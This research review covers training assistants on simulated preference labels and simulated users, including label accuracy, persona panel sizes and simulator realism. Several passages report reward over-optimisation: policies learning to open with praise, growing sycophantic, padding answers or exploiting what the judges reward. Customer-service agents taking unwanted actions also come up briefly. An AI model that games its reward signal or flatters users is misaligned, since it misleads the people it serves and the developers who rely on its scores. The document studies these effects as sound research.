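Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *HRLAIF*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, that even a win rate from human evaluators can mislead. They examined where model labels go wrong, but did not train a policy on human labels. They trained a policy with 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's labels for answers to 18,500 prompts. Human evaluators then chose the better of two answers to each of 240 Chinese prompts, and judged whether each answer was satisfactory on its own, meaning honest, harmless and useful.

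| Policy | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| ChatGPT labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Hybrid labels, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

In the middle of training, people preferred the new policy's answers even though fewer of them were satisfactory. One prompt asked for the line that follows a famous line of classical Chinese poetry. The starting model gave it. The policy trained on ChatGPT's labels added more of the poem and a long explanation that was partly wrong. When both answers were correct, people preferred the one with this kind of extra detail.

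ChatGPT's labels favoured detailed answers because it often failed to identify the correct one. Its labels matched human checks on 78% of pairs for open questions, but on only 56% for maths and 48%, about the rate expected by chance, for multiple-choice questions.

ChatGPT still produced the hybrid labels, but it used known correct answers. It first extracted the final result from each answer and compared it with the correct one. Correct answers ranked above wrong ones, which counted as tied, and ChatGPT compared the reasoning only among correct answers. This raised label accuracy to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple-choice questions. For safety, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to find about 1,000 prompts that drew harmful answers from the starting model, and had the starting model rewrite those answers to be harmless.

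Satisfaction on multiple-choice questions fell from 60% to 55% with the basic labels but rose to 75% with the hybrid ones, which also brought satisfaction on safety prompts to 100%. Satisfaction on maths stayed at 25% throughout, and satisfaction on rewriting, classification, extraction and reasoning remained below the starting model's.

Each category had only 20 prompts, so a difference of 5 percentage points is one answer. Overall, the starting model gave 151 satisfactory answers, the policy trained on basic labels gave 140, and the policy trained on hybrid labels gave 156. The hybrid policy's gain of five answers could easily be chance. The harm from basic labels is better established, because that policy's average score on four standard tests also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the hybrid policy's score stayed at 47.3. Both policies' scores declined with longer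 training.

This repair is possible only when someone can supply a correct answer. There is no answer key for whether the long or short reply about sleep is better. Persona feedback is meant for questions like this, so a developer who uses it still needs a separate check on facts and reasoning.

### How a small systematic error grows

ChatGPT mislabelled about half of the multiple-choice pairs, but much rarer errors can do damage if they all favour the same feature. Suppose a simulator labels 10,000 pairs, and in 200 of them only one answer opens by praising the user's question. People are indifferent to the praise and choose each kind of answer 100 times. The simulator favours praise and mislabels 80 of these pairs, so it chooses the flattering answer 180 times. It labels the other 9,800 pairs exactly as people do.

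The simulator agrees with people on 99.2% of pairs, far above any figure in the studies of individual personas. Yet a reward model trained on its labels gives answers that open with praise a reward log(180/20) = 2.2 higher than answers that don't. If the starting model opens 1% of its answers with praise, the odds of praise are 1 to 99, and in the ideal case training multiplies them by exp(2.2/β).

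| β | Answers that open with praise |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% |

If the 80 errors had been spread at random over all 10,000 pairs, one or two would have fallen among the 200 that matter, and praise would have gained almost nothing. The overall agreement rate would be the same in both cases, so it can't show how the errors are distributed.

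*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found a similar effect with formatting. When less than 1% of the training data favoured a particular format, the reward model became noticeably biased towards it, and DPO, PPO and choosing the highest-reward answer from several samples all exploited that bias.

Human labels also have systematic biases. The raters for Dubois and colleagues preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and after 40 steps of PPO on their labels, the average answer grew from 278 to 683 characters. Some of the added detail was useful and some was false. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model credited the German people. The policy trained on human labels gave a short history in which Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor, and the one trained on the simulated crowd wrote about a Roman town called "Berlinium".

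*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and reward in the starting model's answers. For a trait that is either present or absent, the change at the start of optimisation is approximately

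p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it) / β,

where p is how often the starting model shows the trait. Very rare traits therefore grow slowly at first, then faster as they become common. A developer who checks the policy early may see no problem.

A policy can pick up bias from its labels without a clear change in its answers. In *BA-DPO* (2026), ordinary DPO on human annotators' labels changed the share of answers with markdown formatting by only 0.035, less than the variation between training runs, but a measure of formatting bias on held-out data rose to 0.066. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In the same experiments, a method that penalises length cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with markdown to 70%, higher than with ordinary DPO.

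Targeted tests can find such errors better than overall agreement can. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) creates pairs of answers that differ in one suspect feature, then compares the reward model's choices with people's. In the praise example, 200 such pairs would have exposed the problem. However, the developer has to suspect a feature before testing for it.

Checks of an LLM judge against human judgment also need repeating as the policy improves. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a health coach entirely on an LLM judge's scores. A trained practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of 80 pairs of replies taken from across training. Early in training, one reply in a pair often contained an obvious coaching mistake, such as unsolicited advice. Later, both replies were competent and the judge had to rely on subtler features,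 which the practitioner might have weighed differently.

### Newer comparisons and the missing persona experiment

The main comparisons with human labels date from 2023. Current judge models are much more capable than PaLM 2 or the first GPT-4 and may make fewer factual errors, but that doesn't mean their preferences match people's.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares policies trained on 50,000 of Anthropic's original human labels with policies trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four annotators made 250 comparisons for each pair of policies. When the policies were trained with IPO, a method related to DPO, the annotators preferred the one trained on the probe's labels. With DPO, they preferred the one trained on human labels, although the probe's labels still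 did better than random ones. Whether simulated labels can replace human ones may depend partly on how well the training algorithm tolerates noise. However, with 250 comparisons, each win rate is uncertain by about ±6 percentage points.

The probe isn't a persona either. There seems to be no published experiment, or at least none that is easy to find, that trains one policy on persona labels and another on human labels for the same pairs, then has people choose between the two policies' responses.

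Some studies train on synthetic preferences with the aim of personalising answers for real users. *FSPO* (2025) uses preferences that GPT-4o scores with a description of the user in its prompt. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses synthetic preferences to learn the features on which people's tastes differ, then estimates each real user's taste from 15 choices. In a test with 28 volunteers, people preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's original answers 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Synthetic preferences can therefore help personalise answers for real people who have supplied some choices of their own. The test doesn't show how the method would compare with one trained only on human preferences.

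The missing experiment would need at least three policies: one trained on labels from people, one on labels from personas based on those people, and one on labels from the same language model without a persona. The third policy is needed to tell whether the personas contributed anything. Detecting a preference of 53 to 47 between two policies would take 2,200 comparisons. At the $0.30 per comparison that Dubois and colleagues paid, that would cost about $660 for each pair of policies, in addition to the cost of the training labels.

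## Policies trained against simulated users and tested on people

A policy can also learn from whole conversations with a simulated user. At least three research teams have trained assistants this way and then had real people use them. None compared these assistants with one trained on live human feedback, so the results show which simulated users are useful for training but give only indirect evidence about whether simulated users can replace people.

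### An experiment that changed only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user. They used the same training method for every copy, and the same two language models scored the conversations. In the main comparison, all the simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

The simplest role-playing simulator received a goal and generated every message, including the first. A second version started with a real user's first message from WildChat and generated the rest. A third did the same with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fine-tuned simulator also started with a real message, but it had learned from 268,636 recorded conversations how to write the later messages and when users leave.

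Each assistant went through about 100,000 simulated conversations in three days, using about 600 hours of GPU time. That comes to about $1,700 at the roughly $2.80 an hour implied by the hate-speech study's rental figures. In the later test with real users, participants earned $15 an hour and took a median of 78 seconds to write a message and 128 seconds to choose between two replies. Five rounds at that pace take 17 minutes, so 100,000 such conversations with people would cost over $400,000.

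For that test, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. In each of at least five rounds, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one. The conversation continued from there.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
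| Fine-tuned simulator against untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator had no detectable benefit, although the interval doesn't rule out a small one. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. In their comments, participants often described its replies as personal and well organised, but some found them too long or too literary. Suh and colleagues don't report win rates for replies of equal length. In the summarisation test by Lee and colleagues, adjusting for length removed more than half of the apparent gain.

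### What the personas added

People tried only the simplest role-playing version, so the evidence on personas comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that are not in WildChat's public release. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation. A panel of three language models that supplied no rewards in training then checks the reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The assistant that meets more requirements wins the comparison.

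| Practice partner in training | Win rate against untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play, invented first message | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, real first message and persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, real first message | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The persona version did almost six points better than the simplest role-play, but most of that gain probably came from the real first messages. In direct comparisons, adding real first messages gave a win rate of 55.2%, and then adding personas gave 51.0%. The margin of error for the personas' win rate was 2.8 points, so they may have contributed nothing. When Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant, the personas' win rate was 52.2%, still within the margin of error.

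These personas were short instructions about manner and did not represent particular people, so the result doesn't show how digital twins would perform as practice partners.

The role-playing simulator in the test with people invented its first messages, while the fine-tuned one used real ones, and this difference may explain some of the 57.3% win rate. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 60.0% of comparisons when both simulators began with real messages, so that simulator's later messages must have helped too.

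The benefit was largest in open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing, than the one trained with the simplest role-play. The difference was not significant in maths and coding.

### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Replacing the role-playing model with a stronger one didn't help. When Suh and colleagues used the newer Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to play the personas, the resulting assistants beat the untrained one in 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons, not significantly different from the original 61.3%.

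Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but only at the top of the range tested. Assistants trained against simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had win rates of 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns real users' habits more accurately from the recordings, whereas a stronger role-playing model just writes more fluently.

They also paired each assistant with simulated users that were not used in its training. The table gives the average score from the same two judge models that supplied the training reward, converted to a 0–100 scale. The last row uses a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on a separate set of WildChat conversations.

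| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-play | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Tests with the fine-tuned simulators show differences between the three training methods, and these differences grow as a conversation gets longer. In tests with only the simplest role-play, all three methods seem to work equally well. Suh and colleagues therefore propose testing with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap substitute for testing with people.

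Testing with the fine-tuned simulator instead of people ranked the assistants correctly but greatly overstated one of the gains. Training with the simplest role-play raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 12 points, from 60.9 to 72.9, yet people showed no preference for it over the untrained assistant. Training may have taught the assistant what these two judges reward, a form of the over-optimisation described earlier. Testing with different simulated users can't detect this problem if the judges stay the same.

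Suh and colleagues also compared the simulators' messages with what real users had written at the same points. Simulators that matched people in message length, in meaning and in when they ended the conversation tended to produce better assistants. Matching people's capitalisation or word length made no clear difference. Role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation. With so few simulators, these patterns only suggest which features to check first.

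The fine-tuned simulator learned how people respond to two older OpenAI models, so its messages may become less realistic as the assistant in training starts to write differently. Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns at a time from the middle of real conversations, or collecting new conversations as the assistant changes. Collecting new conversations brings back some of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid.

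### Recorded conversations without a simulator

A developer with enough recorded conversations to fine-tune a simulator could also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tried this by cutting off each conversation after a user's message, having the assistant write the next reply, and scoring that reply with the same two judges.

On WildBench, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one 67.9% of the time and beat every assistant trained with a role-playing simulator. It won 49.3% of comparisons against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, a tie within the margin of error. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with every test partner, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

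WildBench suits the assistant trained on recordings, because both its training and the test involve writing one reply to a fixed history. Such training does not reward a clarifying question that improves the result three turns later, which is the main reason to simulate whole conversations. This assistant was never tested with people, so we don't know whether they would notice the difference.

The recordings came from people, but the two judge models again supplied the reward, so nobody had to rate them. Suh and colleagues found that real users' messages are valuable as training material. The experiment can't show how any of these assistants would compare with one that real users had rated throughout its training.

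### How simulated customers behave

The role-playing simulators may have failed because they are too easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one behind *TellOnce*, measured how simulators differ from people. They had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an agent to change a flight or return an order, and the agent uses software tools to do it. The people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

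| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People playing customers gave out information gradually and sometimes complained when the agent made a mistake. Simulated customers tended to provide names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, and to politely suggest another approach when something went wrong. The counts behind this comparison come from word lists and text patterns, so they are approximate. The people were also working from written briefs about a customer's problem, and someone who had really lost a booking might be angrier.

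The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Training with such simulated customers exposes an assistant to few of the situations in which it is most likely to fail.

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. For each habit, such as politeness, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

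similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages the similarity scores for four areas of conduct with two other scores, which measure how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people and how closely the simulator's ratings match people's. One group of people compared with another scores 92.7 on the index, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Because the conduct scores use averages, a simulator that makes every customer slightly polite can score as well as one that reproduces the mix of polite and blunt customers.

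The four simulators fine-tuned to imitate people scored 46.9 to 67.2, lower than most of the prompted ones. This seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, whose best simulator learned from WildChat, as did UserLM-8B, one of the four. But customer service differs from the open-ended conversations in WildChat, and τ-bench requires the customer to follow a detailed brief. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The agent also completed fewer tasks with these four simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' failure to follow instructions. Suh and colleagues had warned that their own simulator would struggle with τ-bench for this reason. Fine-tuning on real messages helps when they resemble the conversations the assistant will have, so a developer in a new field would have to collect messages from that field.

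Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the differences by adding a description of how real customers behave to GPT-5 mini's prompt, which they tested on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviors moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rate moved further from its rate with people.

### Prompted simulators that did help

Two other studies trained assistants with prompted simulators and found benefits when people used the assistants. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained an assistant to consider how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. Their method uses a role-playing simulator to generate the next few turns before scoring a reply, so a useful question can score well if it leads to a better answer. When 201 people each wrote a document with an assistant, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and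 reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

This is hard to reconcile with the 50.6% that Suh and colleagues found, especially since they used *CollabLLM*'s role-playing prompt and scoring rubric and followed its study design. But *CollabLLM* also rewarded the quality of the finished work and penalised long conversations, and those parts of the reward can be informative even if the simulated user is too cooperative. It started from a larger assistant, with 8 billion parameters, which may have been better able to learn when to ask a question.

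The two studies also asked people for different judgements. Participants in *CollabLLM* worked with one assistant and rated the experience, while those in the later study chose between two replies in every round. People making that choice may prefer a reply that offers a draft straight away to one that asks about the intended reader, even if the question would have saved time. An experiment that varied both the simulator and the reward could separate these explanations.

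Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, kept the prompted simulator but searched automatically for better persona instructions. They began with a short program that generates personas for each customer-service task. A language model repeatedly rewrote the program, and the search kept the versions that scored best on two measures. One was how human a classifier rated the simulated customers' messages, using 19 features such as message length and politeness. The other was how much of the range of real customers' behaviour the personas covered.

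The search needed real conversations for both measures, and Chopra and colleagues used those that Zhou and colleagues had collected. It produced specific instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message and answering only one of the agent's questions at a time. For retail tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1, the average of the four conduct scores rose from 50.8 to 68.3, compared with 87.8 for people. The search's starting program scored 51.8, so inventing personas without checking them against people raised the average by only one point.

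In a blind test, 16 people read conversations and judged whether the customer was human. They said yes for 80.4% of the customers with the new personas, 80.0% of the real customers and 46.5% of the default simulated ones.

Chopra and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of a Gemma 4 agent on successful simulated conversations. They trained one copy only on conversations with the default simulator and the other on a mixture that included the new personas. Thirty-six people had a total of 239 chats with the two agents.

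| | Default simulator only | With new personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Agent took an unwanted action | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The reported 23% improvement in task success is relative, and amounts to 6.9 percentage points. If each agent took part in about 120 chats, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −5 to 19 points, and it would be wider after accounting for each participant holding six or seven chats. When Chopra and colleagues compared the agents within each task, the personas doubled the odds of success, whereas the overall percentages imply that the odds were multiplied by about 1.4. The direction of the effect is encouraging, but its size is very uncertain.

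The study interface may also have helped by making participants more like the personas, which were designed to release information gradually. It gave participants the facts of each task gradually and offered optional suggestions about what to say and how to behave, which avoided stilted role-play.

The results of Chopra and colleagues and of Suh and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Chopra and colleagues' comparison agent had practised with the default simulator, so their study shows that realistic simulated users are better than cooperative ones, but not that practice with default simulated users is better than no practice. In both studies, the more successful simulator drew on real people's conversations, which Suh and colleagues used to fine-tune the model and Chopra and colleagues used to choose its instructions. Real conversations may therefore matter more than whether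 the simulator is prompted or fine-tuned. *CollabLLM* remains the exception, most likely because of its reward.

### Ratings from customers, models and software

A simulated user may have to rate conversations as well as write realistic messages. Zhou and colleagues also compared ratings of the same τ-bench conversations from the people who had taken part, language models, and the benchmark's automatic reward. The model ratings are validated in the sense used here because a person had judged each conversation.

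GPT-5.1's ratings were about as accurate as the average model's. It rated the experience much higher than the participants did, overestimating how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall score by 18%. But it rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

As with a persona panel, this generosity would cancel out in comparisons if it were the same for every reply, but these averages don't show whether it was. Comparisons would be biased if the model didn't penalize faults, such as repetitive questions, that annoyed the people who had to answer them.

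The automatic reward is 1 if the database ends up exactly as expected, and 0 otherwise. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, about the same as the 67% for conversations with a reward of 1. They judged the other 33% of conversations with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency and of how human the agent seemed also hardly differed between the two groups of conversations.

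Some of this disagreement comes from errors that later audits found in the benchmark's tasks and rewards. Some comes from real differences in what people and software measure. An agent can solve a customer's problem in a way the benchmark didn't anticipate, or please a customer with a refund that the company's rules forbid. Chopra and colleagues' participants thought the better agent had completed 62.6% of the tasks, although it had succeeded in only 36.4%. A developer who trains an agent on customer satisfaction would still need to check that it did the job correctly, and one who trains it on the automatic reward would learn little about whether customers are satisfied.

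### A simulator that rates the assistant itself

Naous and colleagues built their self-rating simulator from Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using about 130,000 WildChat conversations.

The simulator's assessment of each reply includes a rating from 1 to 5, which can replace a separate judge's score. It also includes a first-person thought, a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions, the type of reaction, and a few words on what the user liked or disliked. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the 238,636 assessments used as examples and classed 85% of the reactions as neutral, 14% as criticism and 1% as praise. If these labels are right, users usually don't say in their messages whether they liked a reply, so a simulator that only imitates messages gives a developer little to use as a reward.

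Naous and colleagues averaged each simulator's ratings over all the turns of a conversation, then compared these averages with the users' own ratings of the 909 SimulatorArena conversations. The table shows the rank correlations for simulators that used only a prompt and for those trained to write assessments.

| Model size | Documents, prompted | Documents, trained | Maths, prompted | Maths, trained | All, prompted | All, trained |
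|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training the simulators helped mainly with documents, where a user's taste matters more than whether an answer is correct. The overall gain was significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Prompted simulators improved steadily with size while trained ones hardly improved, so a larger prompted simulator might match a trained one.

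A version of the 12-billion-parameter simulator that wrote only the rating was better than the version that wrote a full assessment at criticising the assistant when real users had done so, and its ratings were closer to Gemini's estimates. But its messages were less realistic, so the best simulator for scoring an assistant may not be the best one for talking to it.

Naous and colleagues then trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with five combinations of simulator and reward. All the simulators had 4 billion parameters, and the separate judge had 14 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the assistants on WildBench.

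| Simulator | Source of reward | Operations in training (× 10¹⁹) | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 5.26 | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator's own rating | 2.10 | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned on messages only | Separate judge | 5.29 | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with assessments | Separate judge | 5.48 | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with assessments | Simulator's own rating | 2.45 | 41.4% |

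With the assessment-trained simulator, dropping the judge reduced computing from 5.48 × 10¹⁹ to 2.45 × 10¹⁹ operations (55%), with no loss of quality on this test. These figures cover only the reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning the simulator or generating the assessments with Gemini. A smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, would also have reduced computing, but it produced almost no improvement in early experiments.

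The differences between the simulators are small. All five combinations raised the score by 11 to 13 points, with 1.6 points between the best and the worst. Naous and colleagues report variation across three rounds of answers from each trained assistant, which doesn't show how much the result would change if they repeated the training. The scores may also favour the assessment-trained simulator, because it learned from Gemini's ratings and Gemini then scored the assistants it helped to train.

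Suh and colleagues found a larger effect with the same assistant. On WildBench, it met 37.8% of the requirements after training with the role-playing simulator that used real first messages, and 42.9% after training with the fine-tuned simulator. In the nearest comparison by Naous and colleagues, with a separate judge in both cases, the gap between prompting the simulator and fine-tuning it on messages was only 0.8 points. Their simulators were much smaller, and their judge scored every turn instead of the whole conversation. Scoring every turn may make a realistic user less important, because the assistant gets direct feedback on each reply.

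No one has yet asked people to use the assistants that Naous and colleagues trained. Based on the WildBench results, a developer who wants to save computing could prompt an ordinary model to play the user and rate the replies. That option used the fewest operations and came within one point of the best result. However, people did not prefer an assistant trained with this kind of simulated user to an untrained one.

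## How many simulated evaluations a persona panel needs

A developer who uses a persona panel has to decide how many personas should rate each response. With too few, the highest-rated response depends on which personas happen to be in the panel. Adding personas makes the result more stable, and the developer can work out how many are enough for stability without collecting human feedback. A stable result may still differ from human judgments, because a panel can repeat the same error every time.

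### How many ratings settle one comparison

Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, calculates how large a panel must be to put two items in the same order as an unlimited number of personas would. Suppose L personas rate response A and another L rate response B. Let Δ be A's lead in average rating if unlimited personas rated both, and σ² the variance of single ratings. The average of L ratings has variance σ²/L, so A's observed lead D has mean Δ and variance 2σ²/L. When L is large, D is approximately normal. The panel gets the order wrong if Δ is positive but D is zero or less.

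D ≤ 0 means the same as exp(−tD) ≥ 1, for any positive number t. The probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 is never greater than its average, so

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ average of exp(−tD) = exp(−tΔ + t²σ²/L).

This holds for every t, and t = LΔ/(2σ²) gives the lowest limit:

P(D ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−LΔ²/(4σ²)).

The limit depends on the panel size and on the ratio Δ²/(2σ²), which compares the gap between the responses with the noise in the ratings. A developer will compare many pairs, and some have tiny gaps. Kang therefore sets aside a share q of the pairs, those with the lowest ratios, and assumes that the panel may get all of them wrong. If κ is the ratio that the remaining pairs reach or exceed, the chance of a mistake on a randomly chosen pair is at most

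q + exp(−Lκ/2).

To keep the second term below δ, the panel needs

L ≥ (2/κ) × ln(1/δ).

For example, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations gives κ = 0.02. With δ = 0.05, each response then needs 300 ratings. Halving the gap raises this to about 1,200.

The developer also has to decide how small a difference matters, because Kang's calculation covers only pairs that differ by at least a minimum amount, such as one edit to a prompt. A smaller minimum includes pairs that are harder to tell apart, which lowers κ and raises the number of personas needed.

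### Eight advertising campaigns

Kang applied the formula to TextBO, a system that improves advertisements by repeatedly rewriting the prompt for an image generator. To score an ad, Kang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash one person's survey answers from Twin-2K-500 and had it rate from 1 to 5 how likely that person was to click. Each rating was an average of the possible ratings weighted by the model's probabilities, as in the direct ratings of Lee and colleagues. TextBO received only the average over 200 personas.

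For each of eight invented campaigns, Kang tested 100 one-step improvements to the prompt and estimated κ with q = δ = 0.05, which limits the chance of a mistake to 10%. The table below gives the gap that corresponds to κ, in standard deviations of a single rating. The last column gives the number of ratings at which the panel would misorder a pair with that gap 5% of the time, using the exact normal probability instead of Kang's limit.

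| Campaign | κ | Gap | Ratings per ad, Kang's bound | Ratings per ad, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric family car | 0.132 | 0.513 | 46 | 21 |
| Meditation app | 0.131 | 0.511 | 46 | 21 |
| Project management software | 0.075 | 0.389 | 80 | 36 |
| Banking app | 0.030 | 0.243 | 203 | 92 |
| Wireless earbuds | 0.023 | 0.215 | 259 | 117 |
| Eco-lodge | 0.009 | 0.137 | 637 | 288 |
| Plant-based burger | 0.005 | 0.101 | 1,180 | 533 |
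| Swiss watch | 0.005 | 0.096 | 1,303 | 589 |
| Average | | | 469 | 212 |

The requirement varies almost thirtyfold between campaigns that used the same personas, model and rating scale. No single panel size is right for every task, so a developer has to estimate κ for each new one. (The bound's figures come from Kang's table; the paper's text gives a slightly lower maximum and average.)

Kang concludes that TextBO's 200 personas were "not too bad" and that 500 would have been a more cautious choice. By the bound, 200 personas are enough for three campaigns and 500 for five. But the bound overstates the chance of error. At the panel sizes it gives, the exact chance of misordering a pair at the threshold is 0.7% rather than 5%. Since the panel would also do no worse than a coin toss on the pairs set aside, the overall chance of a mistake is about 3% rather than 10%.

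The estimates of κ are uncertain, however. Each campaign has 100 prompt changes, so the 5% cut-off depends on the few changes with the smallest gaps, and Kang gives no margin of error.

A panel needs fewer personas if each one rates both items, because a persona's tendency to rate high or low then cancels out. If the two ratings have a correlation of ρ across personas, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.8, the watch campaign would need 261 personas instead of 1,303. In the A/B tests of Benomar and colleagues, where each persona saw both designs, 500 personas did almost as well as 935.

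Comparing more than two items takes a larger panel. Ten policies form 45 pairs, and Kang suggests dividing δ by the number of pairs. With δ = 0.05, this raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.8, so the panel must be about 2.3 times as large. This correction controls only the chance errors on pairs whose gaps exceed the threshold. With q still at 5%, about two of the 45 pairs would have gaps too small for the panel to resolve reliably.

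These numbers apply when a single comparison has to be right, such as the choice between two finished policies. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so the errors of single personas partly average out. A total of 46,900 persona choices could cover 100 pairs with 469 personas each, or 46,900 pairs with one persona each. One persona per pair trains the reward model on far more responses, but the labels are noisier, and in AlpacaFarm noisy labels led to over-optimisation.

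### When replacing people is only a change of panel

The theorem in Kang's paper gives two conditions under which replacing human raters with personas is, for an optimisation method, the same as moving the test from one population to another, say from New York to Jakarta. This is a narrower claim than the paper's title, which suggests that personas can take the place of people.

1. The method receives only the combined score, not individual votes, comments or information about who voted.
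2. The score depends only on the item itself, not on who or what produced it.

If both conditions hold for the human panel and for the persona panel, each panel works like a fixed rule that turns an item into a random score. The method submits items and receives scores in both cases, and only the rule differs. Kang proves that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Kang acknowledges that the result looks almost tautological, but it is useful in practice because a developer can check both conditions.

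An example with a two-member panel shows why leaked votes matter. Each member votes yes or no on a response, and the combined score records only whether they disagree.

| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes vote for response 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of a yes vote for response 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of disagreement on response 0 | 18% | 18% |
| Chance of disagreement on response 1 | 48% | 48% |

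The two panels give every response the same combined score, so a method that receives only those scores can't distinguish them. Suppose the method also receives the individual votes. It submits response 0, then submits response 1 if the first member votes yes, or response 0 again if the member votes no. It switches to response 1 in 10% of cases with panel X and 90% with panel Y, so the chance of disagreement in the second round is 21% with X and 45% with Y.

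Several common ways of using simulated feedback break the first condition.

| What the training method receives | First condition |
|---|---|
| The panel's average rating as a reward | Met |
| The panel's majority choice for each pair | Met |
| One anonymous persona's choice for each pair | Met, as a panel of one |
| Every persona's choice, with its identity | Broken |
| A written critique from each persona | Broken |
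| A simulated user's messages during a conversation | Broken |

Critiques are the most tempting way to break this condition, because they tell an optimiser what to change. If one persona complains that an answer never mentions fishing, a program that rewrites prompts can add fishing to satisfy that persona. The program may then be learning how this language model portrays an angler. A developer who reads the personas' comments and adjusts the training by hand also breaks the condition. Training can still succeed, and critiques may well be worth having, but Kang's theorem no longer applies.

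People often break the second condition. Kang cites experiments in which people rated the same advice differently when it was labeled as AI-generated. Ordinary A/B tests usually meet the condition because users don't know which method produced the page they see. A persona panel can meet it if the developer leaves the policy's name out of the prompt and uses the same judge model throughout. If a provider updates the model during training, the same response may receive different scores.

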